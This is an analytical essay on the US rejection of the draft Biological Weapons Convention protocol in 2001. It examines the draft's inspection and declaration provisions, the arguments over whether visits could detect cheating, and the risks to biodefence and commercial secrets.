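# The US Rejection of the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in 2001

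## The draft protocol and the decision to reject it

On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator Donald Mahley told delegates in Geneva that his government could not support a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), "even with changes". The State Department released the speech as Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The treaty had no compulsory declarations or international inspections, and member states had worked for six and a half years on the legally binding protocol, which would have added both. The talks collapsed within weeks of the speech.

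### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC dates from 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members, 143 of them by 2001, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins for anything but peaceful purposes. Whether a state violates the ban therefore depends on what it intends to do with them. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the equipment that grows bacteria for medicine can also grow them for a weapon.

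James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador who worked on the treaty, told a House subcommittee in July 2001 that he and his colleagues had thought verification impossible in 1970 and 1971 (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002). The negotiators left members to police one another. A state that suspects another of a violation can raise the matter with it directly or complain to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate. By 2001 no state had made such a complaint.

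Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, told the same hearing that US intelligence had established, after years of work, that the Soviet Union and later Iraq were running offensive programmes. Leonard called the Soviet programme enormous and doubted that Russia had closed all of it. The United States and Britain had tried and failed to settle the question in three-way talks with Moscow. The only regular source of information was a yearly exchange of data on biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories, which member states had agreed to in 1986 and expanded in 1991. The exchange was voluntary in practice, and many states submitted little or nothing.

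A group of government experts, VEREX, then studied whether verification was technically feasible. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the group examined 21 possible measures and reported favourably in 1993. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2025) recounts that a special conference of BWC members agreed on a mandate for negotiations in September 1994. The conference created the Ad Hoc Group, open to every member state, and gave it four subjects. UNODA (2023), the UN's disarmament office, lists these as definitions and objective criteria, confidence-building measures, measures to promote compliance, and peaceful scientific cooperation under Article X of the BWC. The mandate also forbade any result that weakened the treaty. The US government never accepted the phrase "verification protocol" and spoke of transparency instead.

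From 1997 the group worked on a "rolling text", a compilation with square brackets around every disputed word or clause. By April 2001 it ran to 343 pages and had around 1,400 brackets. In prepared testimony to Congress, Mahley described bargaining over it as "sterile" (Washington File, *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). No government would give up a position on one clause without knowing what it would gain on another. So on 30 March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued a composite text of a little over 200 pages that proposed compromises on all the disputed points at once. He told delegates that he meant it to make "all delegations unhappy" (Rissanen, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, 2001).

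### How the draft would have worked

The most detailed guide to the composite text is *The Composite Protocol Text* (2001), which compares it with the rolling text clause by clause. Pearson, Dando and Sims, the three academics who wrote the guide, favoured the protocol.

The draft protocol first required each state to declare, within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, any offensive programme it had run between 1 January 1946 and the date the BWC became binding on it, as well as its defensive work over the previous ten years. China had wanted the period for offensive programmes to start in 1925 so that it would include Japan's wartime programme. States then had to submit a yearly declaration by 30 April. It covered biodefence, maximum-containment laboratories, high-containment laboratories of more than 100 square metres that had made vaccines or genetically modified a listed agent,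 containment facilities for plant diseases, specified work with listed agents and toxins, and certain production plants, including vaccine plants.

Under the draft protocol's separate threshold for biodefence, a state would have had to declare a site working on such subjects as virulence or airborne germs if the site used 15 person-years of effort or employed more than 15 people. A state with fewer than ten sites of that size would instead have declared its largest ones, enough to account for 80 per cent of its total effort, and a fallback rule covered experimental work by teams of more than two. Several European governments expected to declare only tens of facilities each, whereas Britain's declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty that served as the protocol's model, had covered more than 550 plants at over 150 sites. A state whose first declaration was a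 year late would have lost access to other states' declarations, with stiffer penalties to follow.

Staff of a new international secretariat would then have made transparency visits to declared facilities picked at random, without any accusation. The draft capped visits of every kind at 120 a year worldwide. Between 60 and 90 of these were to be transparency visits, and between 6 and 30 were for states that had asked for technical help. No state could receive more than seven transparency visits a year, so even the country with the most biotechnology would have faced at most 35 in five years. Every state with declared facilities had to receive at least two in five years, and no facility could receive more than three in that time. Within those limits, a state's chance of a visit rose with the number of sites it had declared. The host government would have decided what the visitors saw inside,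 and the visitors could not have taken samples.

A clarification visit was meant to settle a question about a declaration, such as an omission or an inconsistency, and it used one of the 120 places. The questioned state first had 30 days to answer in writing. If the answer was unsatisfactory, a consultative meeting followed, after which the head of the secretariat could suggest that the state offer a visit. If it made no offer within 21 days, the matter went to the 51-member Executive Council, which could order a visit by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. If the question concerned an undeclared facility, the state could choose ordinary consultations instead. The European Union wanted compulsory visits to both declared and undeclared facilities, while China and Iran thought the procedure unnecessary.

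The draft protocol provided for investigations when a state was accused of breaking the BWC. Field investigations covered the alleged use of a biological weapon or a suspicious outbreak of disease, and facility investigations covered a particular site. Western states wanted a "red light" rule, under which an investigation starts unless the council votes to stop it, while many developing countries wanted a "green light" rule, under which it starts only if the council votes for it. Tóth's draft used both rules, with thresholds based on the members present and voting.

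| Request | What the Executive Council's vote does |
|---|---|
| Alleged use, on the accuser's own territory | Three-quarters against stops it |
| Alleged use, on another state's territory | A simple majority against stops it |
| Suspicious outbreak, on the accuser's own territory | Two-thirds against stops it |
| Suspicious outbreak, on another state's territory | A simple majority in favour starts it |
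| Facility investigation | A simple majority in favour starts it |

Managed access applied once inspectors arrived. Mahley described it to the House subcommittee as the right to refuse an inspector's specific request and answer the question in another way that did not expose a secret. The host of an investigation had to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying, and it negotiated access with the team, but it made the final decision on what access to give.

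The protocol would have taken effect after 65 states ratified it, including a fixed number from each of six regional groups, 33 in all. Pearson and colleagues welcomed this formula because it denied any single state a veto over entry into force. But the Ad Hoc Group negotiating the text worked by consensus, so one government could prevent it from being completed.

### The review in Washington

George W. Bush's administration began a review of its protocol policy in February 2001, led by Mahley, according to Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. Mahley had also led the US delegation under Bill Clinton. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists' working group on biological weapons, wrote in *Allergic Reaction* that negotiators in Geneva considered him an opponent of the protocol. In May the *New York Times* reported that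 the review team had found 38 problems with the composite text and recommended rejecting it. Tóth went to Washington on 22 May to argue for the text. The US delegation had said almost nothing during the April and May session, leaving other governments unsure whether concessions were worth making.

On the day of the announcement, a senior US official speaking anonymously said that there were 37 objections and that every agency agreed on them. The official told reporters that the draft had "zero benefits" and endangered biodefence, commercial secrets and export controls, as Kellerhals (2001) reported in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*. Mahley had told Congress that the review was classified, and the administration did not publish the list, so outsiders could not tell how many of the objections were fundamental and how many concerned only drafting.

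Mahley's account of the problem changed during July. At the hearing on 10 July, Representative John Tierney asked whether anyone could negotiate a protocol with an acceptable balance of gains and risks. Mahley answered that it was possible to devise one, but he did not think it likely to be negotiable because governments were so far apart. On 25 July he told the Ad Hoc Group that the draft's mechanisms would not achieve their objectives and that "no modification of them" would change this. The two statements are compatible on a narrow reading, because the first concerned any protocol and the second concerned this one. Washington File's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) records that, at a press conference after the speech, he still would not rule out a "radically different" protocol. But his objection no longer rested only on what other governments would accept.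 That day he also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not yield useful, accurate or complete information, a problem that bargaining could not solve.

The speech of 25 July gave these grounds:

- Declarations and visits would neither expose nor deter a cheat, because the relevant facilities in the United States alone numbered in the thousands or tens of thousands.
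- The CWC was the wrong model, since chemical weapons need a limited number of recognisable plants and biological weapons do not.
- The draft put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk.
- It broke conditions that the United States needed for ratification.
- Some governments were using the talks to attack export controls.
- Some wanted to fix the meaning of the BWC's own terms, or to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks.

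The last item was a complaint more about other delegations than about the draft. Tóth had taken his definitions of biological weapons and permitted purposes directly from the BWC, and he had kept outbreak investigations in the draft.

### Export controls

According to Rissanen, no subject had divided the negotiators more than export controls. Article III of the BWC forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and Article X commits them to exchanges in biology for peaceful purposes. Western governments met their Article III obligation partly through the Australia Group, an informal body of about 30 states that coordinated their national export controls on chemical and biological materials and equipment. China and Iran saw the group as discriminatory and as holding back poorer countries, and they wanted it abolished. In May 2001 nine states, including India and Mexico, proposed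 that the organisation the protocol would create should regulate exports and settle disputes over refused sales.

Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that one delegation had that week demanded that all parallel export regimes "be dissolved" once the protocol took effect. He replied that the BWC was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty", and that anyone who expected Washington to be flexible on this point was mistaken.

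The composite text gave the critics of the Australia Group little of what they wanted. Section A of its Article 7 required states to have laws on the transfer of relevant agents and equipment. Section B set guidelines for ensuring that buyers used such goods peacefully, with particular attention to four kinds of dual-use equipment, including certain fermenters and aerosol chambers. Under section C, states would report their total exports of that equipment each year, and under section D they could consult one another about transfers. Rosenberg, writing shortly before the announcement, called the US objection "a red herring" and pointed out that these provisions amounted to guidelines. Each state kept full discretion over its exports, there was no binding arbitration, and states would discuss a refused sale only if both agreed.

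Mahley had more or less agreed with her about sections A to D. He told Congress on 10 July that they largely reflected Western values and that the United States would be prepared to support an Article 7 containing only those four. He objected to section E. Under it, he said, the protocol's first review conference would consider banning exports of all biological materials to countries outside the protocol, and could adopt the ban by a two-thirds vote. Such a ban would violate Article X, because a state could belong to the BWC, and so have a claim to peaceful exchange, without joining the protocol. The United States itself might have been such a state. Pearson and colleagues describe a narrower clause, under which a later conference would consider restrictions on only the four kinds of equipment, and whether those restrictions encouraged more states to join.

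Rosenberg's reply does not deal with section E, which other governments also opposed. Italy called restricting trade with outsiders "legally baseless and unacceptable", and the European Union opposed the consultations in section D as well. Both still supported the text and expected to negotiate over these clauses. Leonard also wanted section E changed and thought this was achievable. Mahley feared that reopening the text would let its critics renew their attack and produce something worse, and he suspected that ambiguities elsewhere in the draft already gave them an opening. Leonard thought the critics would give way once they saw that the president wanted a protocol. He recalled that the elder George Bush had gone to Geneva to say that he wanted a chemical weapons treaty. Nobody tried this in 2001, so the disagreement about how other states would have responded remains unresolved. But close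 allies also wanted to change the clause that Mahley had singled out two weeks earlier, so it is a weak reason for refusing to negotiate further.

### The Senate

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the Senate's consent. Mahley said that his delegation had explained since 1995 which conditions the protocol had to meet for ratification, and that the composite text violated some of them. He did not name them in the speech because, he said, everyone in the room already knew them. He conceded that some of the US conditions would "theoretically allow abuse" by other countries, but thought any abuse would be obvious to an objective observer. At the press conference, he added that some governments had ignored the conditions because they wrongly expected the United States to give way at the end.

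This ground is hard to assess without the list. The draft barred reservations to its articles and annexes, so the Senate could not have approved the protocol while exempting the United States from an article it disliked. The Chemical Weapons Convention has essentially the same rule, and the United States joined it in 1997. The Senate's vote would also have depended on whether the president campaigned for the protocol, and President Bush had decided against it.

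### Where other governments stood

About forty countries had backed the composite text as the basis for finishing the work by the end of the spring session. They included the 15 members of the European Union and 13 associated states, Japan, Australia and South Korea. Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Peru and six other countries called it the basis for concluding the negotiations in a statement of 2 May. Few of them liked it as it stood. The European Union regretted that it covered only part of biodefence work and lacked a red-light rule for every investigation. Russia found "a number of unacceptable positions" in it, but said in June that adoption within the year was realistic.

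China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had serious objections to Tóth's draft and asked on 4 May to return to the rolling text. China called his handling of visits, investigations and transfers "one-sided". Pakistan wanted a way to challenge refused exports. Iran wanted the protocol to enter into force only after 50 named states with advanced biotechnology had ratified it. None of the seven rejected the draft outright, and by the last week of the session several were commenting on it in detail. Iran also warned, clearly meaning the United States, that it would not make concessions only to "be surprised at the last stage".

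In *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Whitehair and Brugger reported that an official close to the talks said the United States was the only country not to support the protocol at the July session. This probably overstates the other countries' support. As Rosenberg noted, Washington's silence had let the text's harsher critics hide behind it, and no one found out what they would have done in a final round. In his later history of the negotiations, reviewed in the Arms Control Association's *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, Jez Littlewood called the United States "the principal cause" of the failure but judged the text further from completion than some accounts after the collapse had claimed.

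### Would Clinton have signed?

Secretary of State Colin Powell defended the decision on 29 July by saying that the Clinton administration "probably would have come to the same conclusion". Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council from 1993 to 2001, answered him in *Bioweapons treaty*, published in the Christian Science Monitor on 24 August. She wrote that Clinton's team "would have embraced the protocol" and worked with the Europeans to finish it.

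Harris and Mahley agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Harris accepted that nobody could verify the BWC with high confidence and that the Clinton administration had worried about trade secrets and biodefence. Mahley said that he had made the same points in Geneva under both presidents. They disagreed about what followed from these points. Harris thought the aim had been to make cheating harder and riskier, and that the composite text did enough for that while protecting US secrets. In September 2000, in testimony that Rosenberg quotes, Mahley told Congress that the effect on US facilities "should be manageable" and that on-site activity in other countries had real value. This testimony fits her version better than Powell's.

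To support the protocol, the Clinton White House would have had to overrule parts of its own government. Mahley and Rosenberg, who agreed on little else, both said that senior officials had neglected the policy and left it to feuding agencies. The composite text appeared ten weeks after Clinton left office, so his administration never had to decide on it.

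## Whether the protocol could have caught cheaters

Mahley's central objection was that the protocol would not find a state secretly making biological weapons and would do little to deter one. Lacey (2001), in *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol*, had given Congress most of this reasoning two weeks before the speech in Geneva. Supporters of the protocol accepted many of the underlying facts but denied that a cheater could rely on them. They also thought Washington was holding the draft to a standard that nobody had expected it to meet.

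### Why detection looked hopeless

Lacey began with the treaty's reliance on intent, which means that finding a fermenter full of bacteria does not by itself prove a violation. To learn what the bacteria are for, a government usually needs a source with direct knowledge of the programme. Lacey did not think an international organisation could collect that kind of intelligence.

The small scale of biological weapons work made cheating harder to detect. A militarily useful stock of chemical agent weighs many tons, whereas Lacey measured the biological equivalent in pounds. The equipment needed to produce it fits in a small part of an ordinary building, with no visible sign outside.

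Governments also could not simply list every building capable of the work, since the list would have to include brewers, yogurt makers and university laboratories. Mahley, who put the number of American sites alone in the thousands or tens of thousands, told the Ad Hoc Group that their number and locations kept changing. States would have declared only a selection of sites, and international staff would have visited a random few of those. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness", according to the text in Washington File. He added that most visits would be in the countries least likely to be cheating, because most of the biology was there.

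Even a visit to the right building might find nothing. Roger Majak, an assistant secretary of commerce, told a hearing in September 2000 that modern biological plants can be completely sterilized within hours, as firms need to do when they change products (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). Lacey conceded that investigations could help deter cheating, but he expected the delay in approving one and getting a team to the site to give a violator plenty of time to clean up. The violator could then explain away whatever remained and use managed access to keep inspectors from anything incriminating.

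### The odds of a visit

Suppose a country has 10,000 sites capable of making a biological weapon and declares 50 of them, and international staff visit five declared sites a year, chosen at random. Declaring 50 sites is realistic, since national surveys suggested 40 for Italy and between 30 and 50 for Canada. If each year's draw is independent, the chances of at least one visit are as follows.

| Site | In one year | Over five years |
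|---|---|---|
| Any capable site, declared or not | 5 / 10,000 = 0.05% | about 0.25% |
| A declared site | 5 / 50 = 10% | 1 − 0.9⁵ = about 41% |
| An undeclared site | 0 | 0 |

Mahley's point depends on the figure of 0.05 per cent. If a weapons programme is hidden at an unknown site among the 10,000, the year's visits have one chance in 2,000 of including it. His critics could point to the 41 per cent, because those are the odds for a government that hides a programme inside a declared vaccine plant. But a government that cheats can choose an undeclared site, where the chance of a visit is zero.

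The 10 per cent figure is also somewhat high. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), a paragraph-by-paragraph reply to Mahley's speech, assumed 2,500 declared facilities worldwide. At the draft's ceiling of 90 transparency visits a year, 3.6 per cent of those facilities would be visited annually, and about 17 per cent over five years.

A visit would not necessarily detect cheating. If visitors to a guilty site had a one-in-five chance of noticing something wrong, the 41 per cent would fall to about 10 per cent. Much of the argument between Mahley and his critics was about how likely visitors were to notice.

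Mahley's complaint about geography partly concerns a problem his own delegation had worked on. In September 2000 he told Congress that the United States would not let the number of declared sites decide how often visits took place, since most visits would then be to American sites. He said he had told Geneva many times, "We're not the problem". The draft's yearly limit of seven transparency visits per country would have kept the US share to about 8 per cent if staff made 90 such visits worldwide, and to about 12 per cent if they made only the minimum of 60. Pearson and colleagues thought it needlessly divisive to sort the members of a treaty into suspects and others, and noted that routine inspections under the CWC directly affected fewer than 40 per cent of its members. This is a fair answer on the politics, but it does not refute the factual claim, because under a system that treats all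 members alike, many visits will be to countries that nobody suspects.

### Why Mahley rejected the chemical model

The CWC relies on routine inspection of declared plants. Mahley thought this worked because the ingredients of chemical weapons, which also have legitimate uses, are economical to make in only a limited number of plants. The ingredients are also toxic and corrosive, so the plants need recognisable equipment. Governments could declare all such plants, and inspectors could return to them regularly. If inspectors found an undeclared plant, its absence from the list would be reason enough to question it. There was no comparable list for biology, and inspecting even the declared biological sites as regularly would have taken a larger organisation than anyone in the Ad Hoc Group would contemplate, with staff whose skills were rare.

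He had given more technical reasons at the hearing in September 2000. The CWC sorts dangerous chemicals into schedules, and he doubted that a list of germs would work as well, because the choice of germ depends on the attacker's purpose. The United States had learned from its own former weapons programme that an army wants a disease that does not spread beyond its target, while a terrorist may not care. Looking for high-containment laboratories would not reliably identify weapons work either. In the 1960s American weapons workers had handled anthrax on the open bench, relying on vaccination and on air containment around the whole facility. Chemical inspectors can also work out what happened inside a plant by comparing what enters with what leaves, but this method fails with living organisms because they grow and reproduce.

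Pearson and colleagues replied that Mahley had idealised the CWC. A site that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most tightly controlled chemicals does not have to declare them, and the thresholds for other chemicals are higher. Inspections were also far from regular. For 2000, the CWC's inspectorate planned enough inspections to cover 38 per cent of the plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals and 8 per cent of those handling Schedule 3 chemicals. It planned six inspections for the about 5,500 sites in the much broader class of other organic chemical plants. The 3.6 per cent that Pearson and colleagues calculated for the protocol lies within that range. They also pointed out that Iraq had made chemical agents as it needed them and by varying routes, so even a chemical programme need not look the way Mahley described.

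Leonard told the House Committee on Government Reform that the CWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also depend on what a state intends to do with dual-use materials, and that both were reasonably well verified. He agreed that biology was much more difficult. These replies show that neither intent nor patchy coverage makes inspection worthless. But none of them removes the difference between tons and pounds, which matters most for hiding a programme.

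### What a cheat would have to fear

Leonard told the subcommittee that the protocol would "absolutely not" let the United States be confident of detecting a secret programme in advance. But he argued that a government planning such a programme would have to worry that its clean-up would miss something, or that a defector would bring out information or even samples. He thought it would probably also overrate American intelligence, and he was glad to have enemies think the United States omniscient.

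Rosenberg reported a more specific argument from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. A government that wants biological weapons would ideally use a commercial plant, which gives it cover for its operations and for buying dual-use equipment. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors there, it would move the work to a secret site, which would be riskier and more difficult. On this view, transparency visits would hinder a weapons program even if visitors never found anything.

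Mahley had himself defended on-site questioning in September 2000. He told the subcommittee that he had been on inspections where the hosts were presenting a cover story, and that having people there to ask questions made it more likely that someone would let something slip or contradict a colleague. Visitors could also judge whether the conditions they saw matched the story. He stressed that none of this was foolproof.

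Iraq was the main test case, and people drew opposite lessons from it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) sent inspectors to find and dismantle Iraq's weapons programmes. Leonard recalled that they found far more material for growing bacteria than Iraq could explain. Iraqi officials said someone had accidentally added a zero to the purchase order. Leonard also said that Iraqi attempts to clean up sites had sometimes left traces. Rosenberg wrote that the inspectors quickly spotted inconsistencies but had more difficulty getting hard proof. Christopher Shays, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, thought Iraq had shown how easily a government could frustrate inspectors.

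The Iraqi case supports the claim that informed visitors notice things, but it is a poor guide to how much they would have noticed under the protocol. The Security Council had given UNSCOM sweeping rights of access to a defeated country, whereas the host of a transparency visit would have decided what the visiting staff saw.

Lacey replied that violators "could remove any risk" from visits by working at undeclared sites. Representative Dennis Kucinich raised this with Leonard, who said that a defector might still reveal the site and prompt a request for an inspection. That is true, but the lead would have come from the defector, and the protocol offered very little that would produce such leads, only a way to follow them up. Rosenberg more or less accepted this, writing that the protocol was meant to raise or settle suspicions so that governments could direct their own intelligence to the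 right places. Declarations would have helped a little with that. As Mahley explained in 2000, a government that learned of a declarable activity at an undeclared site would have good reason to ask why it was not declared.

Leonard thought that a government bent on cheating would stay out of the protocol, and Pearson and colleagues agreed. This complicates their case for the protocol, because if the cheats stay out, the visits fall on countries that are complying, much as Mahley said, and the main gain is a list of states that refused to join. Mahley told the July hearing that staying outside a widely supported treaty did a country some political harm. But several of the states that worried Washington had never joined the BWC itself and had suffered no international sanction for it.

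Cleaning up a laboratory would help a violator much less after a disease outbreak. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Mahley told the September 2000 hearing that investigators had later traced the infections to a single afternoon, when an unusual wind matched the pattern of cases. Rosenberg argued that a formal challenge at the time would have forced Moscow to bar inspectors openly, and that the attention might have slowed its later build-up. Her first claim is plausible, but the second is a guess, since the Soviet Union was already violating the BWC despite American suspicions.

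### Verification and transparency

US officials had a fixed definition of verification and had said for years that no protocol would meet it. In *Statement of U.S. Representative Donald A. Mahley*, Mahley (1994) told the conference that set up the Ad Hoc Group that "effective verification" meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time for other states to respond. He contrasted this with a "relaxed" aim, which he called compliance enhancement. He warned that even this would be extremely complex, and that procedures designed for other weapons could create false confidence.

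In 2000 Mahley still held to that standard but was warmer about the lesser aim of transparency. Mahley (2000), in *Ambassador Mahley Gives Status Report on BWC Compliance Protocol*, told Congress that the United States had never expected an effectively verifiable BWC. It wanted more transparency about dual-use sites, and he saw "real value" in that transparency because it could complicate cheating. Koch (2000), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, speaking for the Defense Department, called greater confidence through transparency an important but "more limited goal". Shays summarized Mahley's view as being that the protocol would not do much but was better than nothing, and asked that the record show Mahley nodding.

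Lacey's testimony proves less than it seems to. He concluded that the protocol would not make the BWC verifiable, but the Clinton administration had believed that too. He declined to discuss how much transparency the composite text provided or what that transparency was worth. Brugger reported that Owen Sheaks, the assistant secretary of state for verification, had also left this question out of his written testimony in June.

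The American record was not quite as consistent as Lacey claimed. In April 1999 the United States joined a NATO summit statement, quoted by Pearson and colleagues, that called for a protocol with "effective verification measures". The Ad Hoc Group's mandate was more modest. It called for measures "to promote compliance", and Pearson and colleagues stress that it did not mention uncovering illicit activity. But the passage of the mandate that Dando and Whitby reproduce also states that the measures should apply to "all relevant facilities and activities". The composite text covered only the sites that negotiators thought most relevant, so the mandate's wording gives Mahley some support on coverage.

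His speech in Geneva went further than Lacey had. He said that the draft would not even enhance confidence in compliance, the limited goal he had defended ten months earlier. Tóth's composite text gave him much of the protection he had asked for in September 2000, though it may have been worse than the protocol he had hoped for. He had wanted tightly drawn declarations, much less intrusive routine visits and a majority vote before any clarification visit, and the draft set a stricter two-thirds threshold for ordering one.

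Pearson and colleagues thought the protocol should be compared with the BWC as it stood. By Mahley's count in 2000, only about 75 of the BWC's 143 members had ever submitted one of the voluntary reports. No inspectors checked those reports, and the UN Secretary-General could investigate an alleged attack only if the state concerned invited him. Governments otherwise relied on press stories and on intelligence estimates, which tend to assume the worst. John Gee, the deputy head of the CWC's inspectorate, had said in 1999 that declarations under that treaty "answered a lot of questions" governments had been asking before it took effect.

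On this comparison the protocol would clearly have produced more information, but it is less certain how much it would have deterred anyone. Pearson and colleagues rated the deterrent effect of random visits as "good" and that of investigations as "high", but these ratings were their own judgements, not measurements. Mahley could also accept that the protocol was better than nothing at detection and still reject it if he thought its risks to American secrets outweighed a small gain.

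### Did the United States weaken the draft?

Rosenberg called the complaint that the draft was weak "disingenuous", because the United States had done much to weaken it. She said that Washington had insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites and had decided in 2001 to oppose declaring any production plants except those making vaccines. She also held it responsible for banning sampling during visits, for letting the host control access, and for softening the purpose of random visits from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to increasing confidence in their consistency.

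Statements by US officials support much of this. Majak told Congress that sampling at biological plants was "out of the question". Mahley said in Geneva that the biodefence provisions included "a number of elements the United States has demanded". According to Pearson and colleagues, the American delegation had argued for full declarations from only the larger biodefence sites, with little more than a listing for the smaller ones. They also cite two American working papers from February 2001. One would have let field investigators observe only areas outside buildings, and the other would have let the host refuse a sample. Five months later Mahley complained that other delegations were trying to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks.

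Other parts of the charge have less evidence behind them. Pearson and colleagues agree with Rosenberg that Washington got the number of declared production plants reduced, but neither cites a paper in which the United States asked for this. Rosenberg cites no document for the change in the purpose of visits. On one important point, the United States wanted a stronger text than it got. Mahley told Congress in 2000 that his delegation was demanding clarification visits to sites that a state should have declared but had not. Tóth's draft let the state choose consultations instead.

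Mahley also said that his government had voiced doubts about the whole approach since 1995. His 1994 warning about borrowed procedures supports him, but Pearson and colleagues counted about 16 American working papers out of more than 450 and found none that set out the difficulties he listed in July 2001. The United States had also joined 28 other countries in July 1998 in calling for declarations, visits, investigations and a permanent organisation to run them.

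The record therefore makes it hard to take Washington's complaint about narrow declarations and weak visits at face value, but it does not refute Lacey's argument about undeclared sites. If the United States had conceded every point, governments would have declared more biodefence laboratories and production plants, and visitors would have seen more inside them. The breweries and university laboratories would still have gone undeclared, and a government that wanted to cheat could have used one.

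## Whether inspections endangered biodefence and commercial secrets

Mahley also argued that the protocol would expose secrets that had nothing to do with biological weapons. His case depended on this, because a protocol with even a small chance of discouraging cheating might be worth having if it did little harm. In September 2000 he and officials from the Pentagon and the Commerce Department had told Congress that the United States could protect its secrets. Ten months later he told the Ad Hoc Group that the risk was unacceptable.

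### What declarations could reveal about biodefence

Inspections could have exposed more biodefence work in the United States than in any other country. Mahley estimated in 2000 that the country probably accounted for more than half of the world's biodefence spending, and it shared some of the results with allies. In his prepared testimony of July 2001, released by Washington File, he warned that providing an international body with extensive unclassified information about this work could give an enemy "a roadmap to exploit our vulnerabilities".

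At the hearing, Tierney asked whether Mahley could still make that argument given the protections in Tóth's draft. Mahley conceded that the draft had removed some of the most obvious traps, but he described one that remained, according to the transcript of the House Committee on Government Reform. One declaration would identify a laboratory as a biodefence site, and another would show that it worked with germs or toxins on the protocol's list. An enemy who combined them would know which agents the United States was preparing to defend against and could choose a different one. When Tierney asked for more examples, Mahley said it was the only one he could think of "off the top of my head".

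The danger is real, but the inference is less reliable than Mahley suggested. The draft exempted some biodefence sites from declaration, so an agent missing from the American declarations might still be under study at an exempt laboratory. Some of the information was also already public, such as the Pentagon's vaccination of soldiers against anthrax. Mahley's better point was that the biodefence programme kept changing, so nobody could predict what future declarations would reveal when read together.

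In September 2000 Shays asked what the United States needed to protect from visits, since it did not make biological weapons. Susan Koch of the Defense Department replied that a site might house secret work unrelated to biology, and gave the national laboratories as a possible example. Mahley added that a contractor might be developing a sensitive germ detector, and that the government would not want foreigners to learn how far the work had got.

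Mahley did not want to exempt biodefence altogether. He told Kucinich that nobody would believe the United States was being transparent if it kept all its biodefence sites out of the protocol. In Geneva he argued that no draft could solve the problem. He said the declarations in Tóth's text protected too little, yet their exemptions left room for a cheat to hide. Declarations broad enough to cover all biodefence work would make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable", according to his speech in Washington File. Leonard had told the House subcommittee that nothing in the draft would impair the development of defences, but he did not reply to Mahley's example.

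### What a visitor could learn from a drug plant

Mahley explained to Congress in 2000 that the valuable secrets in a chemical plant are usually temperatures, pressures, timings and catalysts. The reaction takes place inside an opaque vessel, so a company can protect them by covering the computer screens and controlling samples. In a biological plant, the arrangement of the equipment and the medium in which the organisms grow may also be secret, and these are much harder to hide from someone walking through the building.

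Samples posed an even greater risk, because a chemical sample only confirms what the product is, while a living organism may also reveal how the company makes it. Majak pointed out that a competitor who obtained the organism could grow more of it.

The draft banned sampling during transparency and clarification visits, so Mahley concentrated in his Geneva speech on what visitors could see. He argued that a plant's total capacity indicates the size of its market and its likely profit, and that the ordinary layout of its equipment can show how it produces more, or more cheaply, than its rivals. A company would therefore have to shield many innocent-looking things, and it still could not rule out that visitors had worked out its secrets from what remained visible.

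Shielding so much could also look like guilt. Mahley feared that a competitor or a hostile government would use a company's caution as grounds for a false accusation, which the company could refute only at some cost and perhaps after losing business. He told the House subcommittee that Cuba had accused the United States in 1997 of attacking it with a crop pest, and that the United States had to rebut the charge at a special meeting of BWC members. The members believed the rebuttal, he said, but a single firm would find it harder to clear its name.

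Cuba made its accusation without any protocol, so rejecting the draft would not prevent similar accusations. Leonard thought the draft's rules on voting before an investigation were well designed to stop propaganda. Lacey saw no value in the inspections but agreed that the protections would be enough to spare the United States frivolous ones. But Mahley's argument was partly about rumours, and a vote could not stop a government from spreading them after a transparency visit.

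### Experience under the chemical treaty

By the time of the September 2000 hearing, the United States had more than three years' experience of CWC inspections. Koch counted 270 visits and monitoring rotations at Defense Department facilities, according to the record of the House Committee on Government Reform, and to the best of her knowledge none had disclosed sensitive information. Majak's department had hosted ten inspections of private chemical sites. Inspectors sometimes asked for more than the treaty entitled them to. Government escorts then looked for another way to answer the question, such as offering records of what went through a pipe instead of access to the pipe, and no company had to reveal anything against its will.

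Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had studied seven of the inspected companies. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and none thought the inspection had brought bad publicity. Their reported costs ranged from about $6,000 to $107,000. Brock stressed that seven was a very small sample.

None of these inspections covered the kind of biological plant that worried the drug industry, so they do not refute Mahley's point about layout. But although he explained the differences between chemistry and biology at that same hearing, he still testified that managed access could "effectively prevent loss of national security or proprietary information", and that he was confident of equal protection for biological sites by the time a protocol took effect. Koch expected the American negotiating position to protect military secrets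 at least as well as the CWC did, and at lower cost.

These assurances depended on the United States getting what it wanted in Geneva. In July 2001 Mahley confirmed to Tierney that Tóth's draft banned sampling and let the host control access during transparency visits, and said Washington wanted such protections for every on-site activity. The draft already gave the host the final decision on access during an investigation, so it is unclear what further protection he wanted beyond a wider ban on sampling. He cited no new leak or failed inspection to explain why he had become less confident.

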